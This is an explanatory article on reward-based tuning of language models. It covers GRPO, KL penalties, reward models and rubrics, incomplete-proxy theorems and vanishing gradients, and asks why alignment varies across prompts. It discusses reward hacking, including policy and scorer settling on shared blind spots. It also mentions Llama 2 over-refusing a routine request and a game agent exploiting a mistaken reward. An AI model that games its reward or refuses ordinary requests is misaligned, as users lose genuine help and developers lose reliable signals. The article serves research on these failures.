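# Tuning a language model on few reward signals: why its alignment can vary from prompt to prompt, and whether broader feedback helps

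## What does it mean to tune a model on few reward signals?

Tuning by reward is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then usually train it on examples of questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). After that, they have the model write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. When the scores are based on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what the later stages change. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B continues with a jumble of web text, while Tülu 3 405B, which has been through these stages, names George W. Bush and gives his dates in office.

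The reward scores influence what the model becomes good at, but they never measure everything its designers care about. Some record only whether a sum is correct, while others record a single overall impression. People often suspect that such narrow scoring makes a model's alignment (the fit between its behaviour and what designers and users intend) uneven, so that it improves on some prompts, stays the same on others and gets worse on the rest. The usual proposed remedy is feedback on many aspects of an answer.

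### From a prompt to an update

The model being tuned is called the policy and written $\pi(y|x)$, the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training loop. Developers supply a set of prompts and, separately, a way of scoring answers. At each step, the training program draws some prompts, samples answers from the current policy, and scores every answer. It then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, an update computed from answers about cooking can also alter answers about law.

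"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict what score to expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without that network and compares each answer with its siblings. The policy writes $G$ answers to one prompt. If their scores have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $d$, an answer with score $r_i$ receives the advantage

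$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d}.$$

The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. If one answer scores 1 and three score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The update makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even though all four answers may be wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. How much a prompt contributes therefore depends on its reward variance, the spread of scores among the answers the policy is likely to give.

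Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting anywhere the score leads. That matters because the reward signal is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective": the thing training optimises is a stand-in for the thing designers want. Reward hacking is the result when training raises the proxy without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. The standard precaution is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The policy then maximises

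$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often the fine-tuned model from which tuning began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the program estimates the penalty token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it, while the score usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

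Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective, $\pi^*(y|x)$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores higher by $\beta$, the tuned policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one. Halving $\beta$ raises this factor to about 7.4 for the same gap in score. A small $\beta$ therefore turns small errors in the score into large changes in behaviour. The objective also averages the penalty over prompts, so it can be low overall even if the policy shifts a lot on a few of them.

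Developers differ on whether to use the penalty. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when reward was sparse, and errors increased as training went on. However, those models started from scratch, so there was no earlier reference model, and the penalty instead tied them to the policy that had written the latest answers. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes a system that solves mathematical problems with tools, leaves the penalty out to allow more exploration. Two models tuned on the same reward can differ a good deal just because only one was trained with the penalty.

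### Where the score comes from

A checker is the simplest scorer. It compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs a program against tests, and returns 1 or 0.

A reward model handles answers that no checker can verify. People, or another language model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a network to give each answer a single score $r(x,y)$ so as to minimise

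$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The quantity inside the logarithm is the model's estimate of the chance that a judge would prefer $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 2 and its rival 1, that chance is 0.73 and the loss 0.31; with the scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss. Zeng and colleagues make the general point that preference data do not determine a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference answer is known. A raw score of 3 on a medical question and 1 on a legal one is therefore no evidence that the model does better at medicine, and measuring variation across prompts requires another method.

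The scores are also rough. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, reported that reward models typically reached at most 60 to 75% agreement with preferences held back from training. They criticised the habit of treating a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. They argued that developers build the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation separately, with no guarantee that improvement in one means improvement in the others.

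A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and another model, the judge, decide which of them an answer met. With $c_j=1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and a weight $w_j$ for each criterion, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

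$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that meets only the essential one scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, and so does an answer that meets only the other two. With $k=1$ the formula reduces to a plain checker, so the checker and the long rubric are two ends of one scale. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge then reads many criteria but gives only one score, and the weighting is left to the judge.

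### Three senses of "few"

People who call a reward narrow may mean that it measures few qualities. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer to a calculation does not measure whether the reasoning was sound or the explanation clear. The reward would still be narrow in this sense if nine more checkers looked at the same answer.

They may instead mean that few independent scorers stand behind the number. Here the count of scores is a poor guide, because scorers can share their mistakes. Suppose $k$ scores have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

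$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. Ten scores with no correlation between their errors are worth ten. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and at 0.9 they are worth 1.1, hardly more than one. Adding scorers does not rescue the situation either, since $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. This bears directly on rubrics. One judge that marks twenty criteria covers twenty qualities, but if that judge has a weakness for confident prose, the weakness may enter all twenty marks.

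Overlap between criteria also distorts the reward. If three criteria restate "the answer is clear" in different words, the weighted sum counts clarity three times. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists one method that adjusts the weights for correlation, but it lists no such correction for most of the methods in its table.

The last sense of "few" is using a single set of criteria for every prompt. Even if the set is long and several independent judges apply it, criteria such as "is concise" and "contains correct information" will still miss that an answer about chest pain should tell the reader when to call an ambulance. Shan and Shao treat general principles as a prior over what might matter in an answer, and a rubric written for one prompt as that prior conditioned on the prompt. An intermediate option that takes less work is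 to vary the reward only by type of query. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) did this by favouring consistent answers to closed-ended questions and allowing more diverse answers to open-ended ones, which raised a separate "gold" reward more reliably than one rule for all queries did.

Tuning on few reward signals is different from training on a narrow set of prompts, though the two are easy to confuse because both can leave a model worse at something. A developer could score answers on thirty qualities but train only on algebra, or train on every subject but score only length. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the feedback was entirely correct but concentrated on one objective. Other skills that the network had already mastered declined, and rebalancing the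 feedback restored them, so a flawed reward cannot explain the decline. The same work cites Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 study made RLHF for instructions well known. They saw regressions on some benchmarks and reduced them in part by mixing general pre-training text back in, which changed the data but not the reward.

However, training on a narrow set of prompts does not always do harm. *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning to questions related to only two mathematical benchmarks, and the tuned model beat its predecessor on every benchmark evaluated, including those the training had not covered. All of these benchmarks tested mathematics, so the result does not rule out losses in other areas. A study that compares a broad reward with a narrow one should therefore use the same prompts for both, because otherwise any difference could come from either the prompts or the reward.

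### Three kinds of variation

Unevenness is a difference in how well one trained model behaves across kinds of prompt. To measure it, an evaluator sorts test prompts into groups (by subject, language or type of request, say), scores each group on a common yardstick, and reports the worst group or the spread beside the average. Take ten groups of equal size and two models:

| | Groups 1–6 | Groups 7–10 | Average | Worst group |
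|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.70 | 0.325 |

These models have the same average, but a user whose questions fall in groups 7 to 10 would certainly notice the difference. If broader feedback raises model B to 0.98 on the six strong groups and leaves the four weak ones unchanged, its average rises to 0.72 but its behaviour becomes more uneven. If feedback instead brings it to 0.80 on the six and 0.50 on the four, its behaviour becomes far more even but its average falls to 0.68. Whether broader feedback raises the average is therefore a separate question from whether it evens out behaviour.

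The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If nine tenths of the test questions came from groups 1 to 6, model B would average 0.89 without having changed.

Worst-group figures tend to come out too low because each is the minimum of several noisy numbers. With 50 pass-or-fail prompts in each group, a model whose true pass rate is 0.70 everywhere will show a worst group of about 0.60 by chance. A gap of that size between the average and the worst group is therefore not evidence of unevenness, but Model B's larger gap is.

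A model is inconsistent if it responds differently to prompts that call for the same treatment, or fails to distinguish prompts that call for different treatment. Evaluators usually test for the first fault by checking whether the model's answers agree across paraphrases. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (2024), for instance, pairs the same input with several wordings of the instruction and measures how consistent the outputs are. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on such a test, so evaluators also need pairs of prompts that look alike but deserve different answers. Lambert and Calandra recall a well-known failure of the second kind, in which Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", a routine computing task, as if the request were about killing a person.

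Instability is variation between training runs, or between stages of one run. The measure is the spread of results across random seeds (training repeated with only the chance elements changed) and across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In one run from *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, checked every 500 steps, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy reward kept rising. Whether the reward seemed to work would therefore have depended on whether training stopped at step 1,000 or step 5,000.

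An average can hide the effect here too. Two runs may both score 0.70 overall but be weak on different groups, so the spread between runs has to be measured separately for each group.

Using several rewards does not by itself make a tuned model's behavior stable. The experiments in *The Policy Cliff* (2025) used three classes of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. A slight change to one of those reward models shifted the tuned policy's performance across a wide range of tests. Such a shift is evidence of the reward's effect only if it is larger than the shift that a new random seed would produce.

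### The claim and its best-known explanation

Some advocates of broader feedback make stronger claims than others. Shan and Shao object that single scores "fail to capture the multifaceted nature of response quality", which concerns what gets measured. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a claim about how even alignment is across prompts. It argues that fixed criteria such as "helpfulness" are too narrow and proposes a checklist for each instruction. It also reports that the other automatic rewards tested helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

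Gunjal and colleagues say rubrics provide a "stable, generalizable training signal", but much of what they mean by "stable" is that results depend less on the size of the judge. The ten runs behind their multiple-choice scores retest a trained model with the options reordered. Because the training isn't repeated, these runs don't measure instability in the sense above.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse, in which a model's answers become repetitive, to overoptimising narrow rewards, but it lists training instability as a separate problem with other causes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that collapsing many values into one score loses important nuances, but adds that keeping many objectives makes training converge more slowly and less stably. If that is right, broader feedback might make a model's alignment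 vary less from prompt to prompt but also make its training less stable.

Wang, Tian and colleagues give the most general explanation of why narrow feedback should matter, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in their April 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A scorer compresses these into something much smaller, often a single number, and so gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards whichever of the equally scored answers is easier to produce. They add that the policy and scorer adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training and may settle on shared blind spots. They conclude that reward hacking often arises because the reward is "too compressed",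 and recommend richer, more explicit feedback as one remedy.

This is a hypothesis, as the authors say when they introduce it, although elsewhere in the survey they call reward hacking an "inevitable" consequence of compression. They support it by sorting published cases under its headings. That shows the idea can fit those cases, but an idea this flexible could fit many others too. Compression is also only one of the three forces it names, so a heavily compressed reward might do little harm under gentle optimisation.

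It is also difficult to apply to rubrics, because GRPO needs one number per answer, so even a rubric of twenty criteria ends in a single score. Information is still lost, but when the criterion scores are added up rather than when the answer is judged. This is how the three-criterion rubric above gave 0.5 to two very different answers.

The hypothesis as it stands also doesn't explain why alignment would be uneven. It describes a gap between score and intention, and a gap of the same size on every prompt would leave a model evenly bad. Compression would cause uneven alignment only if the score's blind spots were larger, or easier for the model to reach, on some prompts than on others. That is plausible, and it can be tested by replacing one overall score with many prompt-specific criteria while keeping the prompts, judge and amount of training the same. If compression causes the unevenness,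 the groups of prompts where the model does worst should gain more than those where it does best. An equal gain in every group would be a good reason to use rubrics, but it would not be evidence that compression causes unevenness.

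## What happens to the qualities the reward leaves out?

If a reward measures only some of the qualities people want in an answer, training might sacrifice the others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out conditions under which this must happen. In their model, a human values many things, a machine (the "robot") pursues only some of them, and resources are limited. The model is not specifically about language models, but applied to prompts, it suggests one way a narrow reward could make alignment uneven.

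### The incomplete-reward model

The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute the human values. The human's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy utility $\tilde U$, which depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and rises with each of them. The other attributes are called unmentioned. The constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, represents limited resources. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lower bound $b_i$. The robot changes the state gradually, without breaking the constraint.

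By Theorem 1, if this process converges to some state $s^*$, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its bound at $s^*$, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. The proxy would then rise, because it does not depend on the attribute that fell. So $s^*$ would not be the proxy's highest point, and the process would not have stopped there. This happens because the unmentioned attribute uses up resources, even if the robot is not hostile to it.

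Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose, for illustration, that each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0. The squares then total 100, and utility is 20. Optimising the two rewarded attributes raises each to about 7.07 and reduces the other two to 0. The sum of the rewarded attributes rises from 10 to about 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

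Utility can only fall from that starting point, because 5 each is already the best possible state. If all four start at 3 instead, utility is 12 and the squares use up only 36 of the 100. A robot that spends the spare resources first will raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each, which brings utility to 18.8. It then drains diversity and well-being, and utility again ends at 14.1, which is still higher than the initial 12.

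Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show that optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Theorem 2 gives a condition for harm, which is that for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Changing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either infeasible or worse than $u$. This tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or takes more and more resources to increase. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

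The reasoning resembles the first proof. Among the acceptable states (those with utility of at least $u$), one has the highest proxy value. From that state the robot can still raise the proxy by reducing an attribute the proxy omits, so it is heading for states outside the acceptable set.

The effect of leaving an attribute out of the reward depends heavily on how far that attribute can fall, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. For example, suppose utility is $x+y$, subject to $2^x+2^y\le 20$, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy covers only $x$. Optimising the proxy leads to about $x=4.25$, $y=0$. Utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. If $y$ could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7 from either start.

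Neth also objects that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. This is a serious problem for applying Theorem 2 to language models, since most scales for rating an answer have a lowest score. Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, avoids this problem. It requires that some attribute the reward omits start above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound be worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that if optimisation converges, utility ends lower than it started. The recommendation example meets the condition if every attribute starts at 5, for a utility of 20, because the highest possible utility with any one attribute at 0 is 17.3. It doesn't meet the condition if every attribute starts at 3, for a utility of 12. For a language model, the starting state is usually the fine-tuned model, so a developer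 would have to ask whether that model already has so much of the omitted quality that no gain in other qualities could make up for losing it.

### From an omitted quality to uneven behaviour

The theorems compare states of one world and do not cover prompts. Inferring from them that alignment varies from prompt to prompt requires the further assumption that the same quality matters more on some prompts than on others.

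Suppose a reward covers accuracy and friendliness but omits conciseness and caution. Suppose also that tuning changes the answers to every prompt as in the recommendation example, so that the two rewarded qualities rise from 5 to 7.07 and the two omitted ones fall from 5 to 0. If accuracy and friendliness have a weight of 1 on every prompt, they contribute a gain of 4.1 everywhere. The loss depends on how much the omitted qualities matter:

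| Prompt | Weight of conciseness | Weight of caution | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | +3.1 |
| Which command lists hidden files? | 0.8 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
| Can I take these two medicines together? | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 10.0 | −5.9 |

The weights are invented, but they show that under a single reward, the same change in style can improve one answer, leave another about as good as before and make a third much worse. The policy may be able to tell a medical question from a trivia question, but it gets no reward for being more careful with the medical one.

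As with compression, leaving a quality out of the reward would not make alignment vary between prompts if it did the same damage on every prompt. Adding the quality to the reward should therefore make behaviour more consistent only if that quality matters more on the prompts where the model does worst.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

Both theorems describe where optimisation ends but, as Neth notes, not how quickly it gets there. Language-model training usually stops long before that point. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality early in training, but no longer does once strong optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. A developer who stops before then may keep the gains without losing much of the omitted qualities.

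However, a training run stops at the same point for all prompts. Suppose that in the example above, conciseness and caution fall together from 5 towards 0 while accuracy and friendliness rise. The answer about Peru improves until the omitted qualities have fallen to about 0.7, the answer about hidden files improves until they reach about 2.6, and the answer about medicines gets worse from the first step. Stopping at 2.6 gives net changes of +2.7, +1.2 and −1.6 respectively. The differences between the answers are about half as large as at the end of training, but the medical answer is still worse than before tuning. Stopping when the average of the three answers is highest does not solve this, because the omitted qualities have then fallen to about 3.2 and the medical answer is already about 1.0 worse.

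The KL penalty has a larger effect on omitted qualities. As explained above, the best policy under the penalised objective weights each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, even if one has far more of an omitted quality. Under the penalty, an omitted quality falls if answers with less of it tend to score higher, but not merely because it earns no reward.

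Suppose the reference model gives a cautious answer 80% of the time and an overconfident one 20% of the time, and the overconfident answer scores 1 point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy still gives the cautious answer about 60% of the time, but with $\beta=0.2$ it does so less than 3% of the time. So with a large enough $\beta$, the penalty can keep a policy well away from the extreme outcome in Theorem 1. These figures are for the best policy under the objective, which training may not reach.

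The constraint may be the weakest part of the analogy. In the model, an attribute the proxy covers can eventually rise only if another falls. Some qualities of an answer do compete this way, such as detail and brevity. Others may improve together, as when better reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar distinction in economic models of people with several tasks. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Rewarding only one of two complementary qualities could therefore improve both.

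Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a less extreme model that draws on the same economic work. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among qualities. A measured quality attracts effort according to the weight

$$\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i,$$

and an unmeasured one according to $(1-\lambda)w_i$ only. Here $w_i$ is how much the designers value the quality, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the score, as opposed to the designers' aims, drives behaviour. Take two equally valuable qualities, one measured (with $r=w=1$) and one not, and let each grow with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is half and half. With $\lambda=0.5$ the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort, and with $\lambda=0.9$ it gets about 1%.

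Wang and Huang argue that some neglect remains even when qualities are correlated, as long as an unmeasured quality is not perfectly correlated with any measured one. They prove their main result but report no experiments. The result compares the agent with an ideal division of effort, not with the model before tuning. An unmeasured quality could therefore improve during training and still count as neglected, so "neglect" here is weaker than the fall in Theorem 1.

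They also claim that a single overall score gives only one dimension of feedback, however much the scorer reads. If so, the same would apply to a rubric whose criteria are combined into one number. But the agent in their main model also maximises a single weighted sum, and it puts extra effort into a quality because that quality has a weight in the sum. On this reading, a rubric that yields one score can still protect a quality if it gives that quality enough weight.

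Correlations can also weaken during training. In Neth's example, a department rewards the number of published papers but not their significance. It may at first get more good research, but later it gets many variations on the same paper. The same could happen with a reward for detailed answers. The model's detailed answers may also be careful at first, until training produces answers that are long but careless.

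### Limiting the impact or updating the reward

The first of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant while the robot optimises the rest. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the human would. In the recommendation example, if each attribute starts at 3, the robot would stop at 18.8 without reducing diversity or well-being. If each starts at 5, it would change nothing, which is right because that state is already the best. They admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult to protect. The KL penalty is a rough substitute, since it discourages helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

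The other remedy is to update the proxy as the state changes. This cannot help if the robot may waste resources, because it could then destroy an unmentioned attribute in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that worst case, the human does best to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute only to raise another. They then rank the attributes by sensitivity,

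$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much utility a unit of resources buys if the robot spends it on attribute $i$. A proxy built from the $J$ most sensitive attributes is sure to improve utility for small changes around the current state. The human must then choose again.

Combining the remedies works best in theory. At each step the proxy covers only two attributes, the most and least sensitive, and the others stay fixed. Suppose the four attributes stand at 8, 4, 4 and 2, for a utility of 18. In this example the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive, so the first proxy covers the 8 and the 2. Optimising their sum brings both to 5.8 and raises utility to 19.7. The next proxy pairs one of these with one of the 4s and brings both to 5. A third brings the remaining two to 5, and utility reaches its maximum of 20.

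Neth objects that this procedure requires the human to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, but people use proxies because they can't measure all of this. A more modest version would be to stop when things seem to be getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. However, someone must still notice the decline, and something other than the proxy may be causing it. Using several proxies at once doesn't guarantee a solution either, since all of them can miss the same quality.

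For language models, updating the proxy would mean collecting new comparisons or revising a rubric during training. Sensitivity may also be a reason to write a separate rubric for each prompt, although the theorem does not prove this. If a reward can include only a few criteria, and the most important qualities differ between a trivia question and a medical one, then choosing the criteria for each prompt makes better use of them than a fixed list does.

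### When a small error is enough

A reward that covers every quality can still trade them off wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such proxy rewards in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Optimising one always leads towards the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no quality can rise without another falling. But if the range of possible states is bounded and some point on that frontier has very low utility, some proxy that covers every quality leads to that point. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

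Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Milder errors in the weights can reduce utility much less than omitting attributes does. If the proxy in the recommendation example gives revenue and engagement three times the weight of diversity and well-being, the first two end at 6.7 each and the last two at 2.2 each. Utility is then 17.9, compared with 14.1 when the proxy omits diversity and well-being, and the maximum is 20.

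If a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of true utility in every state, the state that maximises it is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Optimising a proxy is dangerous when it is accurate in most states but badly wrong in a few. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings, where an agent shares human values on three but rates the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. High average agreement between a reward model and human preferences doesn't rule out such errors.

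*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows another way a modest error can ruin the outcome. In its example, the error is to reward a step towards the goal as though it were valuable in itself. Of the three states, the common one gives no reward, the intermediate one gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward $M$. Each attempt to leave the common state has a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking the agent to the intermediate state, where it can stay or move on to the goal. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

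Let $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 turns in the common state for each visit to the goal, and earns 0.97 per turn on average. If the reward for the intermediate step is mistakenly set to 5 instead of −1, an agent that stays there collects 5 per turn, while one that keeps going for the goal averages only about 1.03. The agent that maximises the mistaken reward therefore stays at the intermediate step forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. The error of 6 is small compared with the 100 for reaching the goal, but much larger than the true average of 0.97 per turn from going for the goal.

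Marklund and colleagues explain how such an error could enter a reward learned from human choices. People often choose something for what it will lead to, as when someone picks vegetables over ice cream for their health. A standard method of learning rewards can then produce a reward that values vegetables in themselves. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder, a step towards the key it needed, and never got the key.

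The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. The proof also depends on the agent being able to collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. A model that receives one score for one complete answer can't do this in the same way, but a model rewarded at each step of a long task might. Marklund and colleagues say a task is vulnerable when the agent can reach the true goal only rarely but can easily return to a step that leads there. The same mistake in a reward could therefore ruin behaviour on tasks with these features and have little effect on others.

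## Why does the same reward improve some prompts and not others?

Alignment can vary from prompt to prompt when the reward leaves out a quality, but it can also vary when the reward is complete and accurate. Reinforcement learning improves a policy on a prompt by comparing the policy's own answers. On some prompts those answers all score about the same, so there is no basis for favoring one over another, even if much better answers exist. Reward models add a separate difficulty because their scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

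### Why the gradient vanishes

For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the average reward of the policy's answers. The reward variance is the average squared distance of the rewards from $V(x)$. To raise $V(x)$, training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient

$$\nabla V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

An answer's effect on the gradient depends on how far its score is from the average, $r-V$, and how likely the policy is to give it. If all the likely answers score 0.2, $r-V$ is close to zero for each of them. An excellent answer that scores 1 has a large $r-V$, but it adds almost nothing to the gradient if the policy gives it once in a million attempts.

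Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the size of this gradient:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6L\,\gamma(x)\,\mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, $L$ is the length of the output, and $\gamma(x)$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so a prompt the policy always fails can have as small a gradient as one it has mastered. Common optimisers rescale the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, but this does not increase the share that comes from a prompt whose reward varies little.

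Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small early language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. One of these was NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer a question about a passage. Before tuning, the model often continued the text instead of answering, and these continuations all scored about equally badly. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the initial standard deviation of the reward correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the reward. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05.

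This correlation could also arise because the training program never happened to sample a good answer. To rule that out, the same team built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label. Reinforcement learning did well when the model already favoured the rewarded label. Otherwise, the reward stayed low throughout training, whereas supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds of input.

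The best remedy for neglected prompts was some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. On NarrativeQA, it raised the reward reached on training prompts from 0.10 to 0.54, with no change to the reward function. Higher learning rates did not help, and neither did two ways of making the sampled answers more varied. A supervised phase with 40% of the steps and 1% of the examples still led to 96% of the reward reached with the full phase. The examples presumably make good answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen them.

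The model's answers to a prompt can change even when the reward gives no gradient on that prompt, because updates from other prompts alter the same parameters. The answers may improve or get worse, and if they get worse, the reward does not correct them. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that still acts on the prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematical problems for which a small model's 512 attempts were either all right or all wrong. When the model trained on these problems, the KL term dominated the updates. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting on such prompts, but some developers leave it out.

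### A limit on the average, not on each prompt

A later theorem concerns the speed of training as a whole. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, asked how long it takes for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount. They proved that the time is at least of the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x')}[r(x',y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

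where $S$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_0$ is the policy before tuning. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result holds whether progress means a rise in the proxy reward or in the true one. The proof assumes very small steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

The variance in this formula is an average over all the training prompts, so the limit is the same for every prompt. If half the prompts have a variance of 0.5 and the other half have none, the limit is the same as if every prompt had a variance of 0.25. The 2025 theorem can therefore explain why a whole run is slow, but the 2023 result is needed to explain why some prompts lag behind others.

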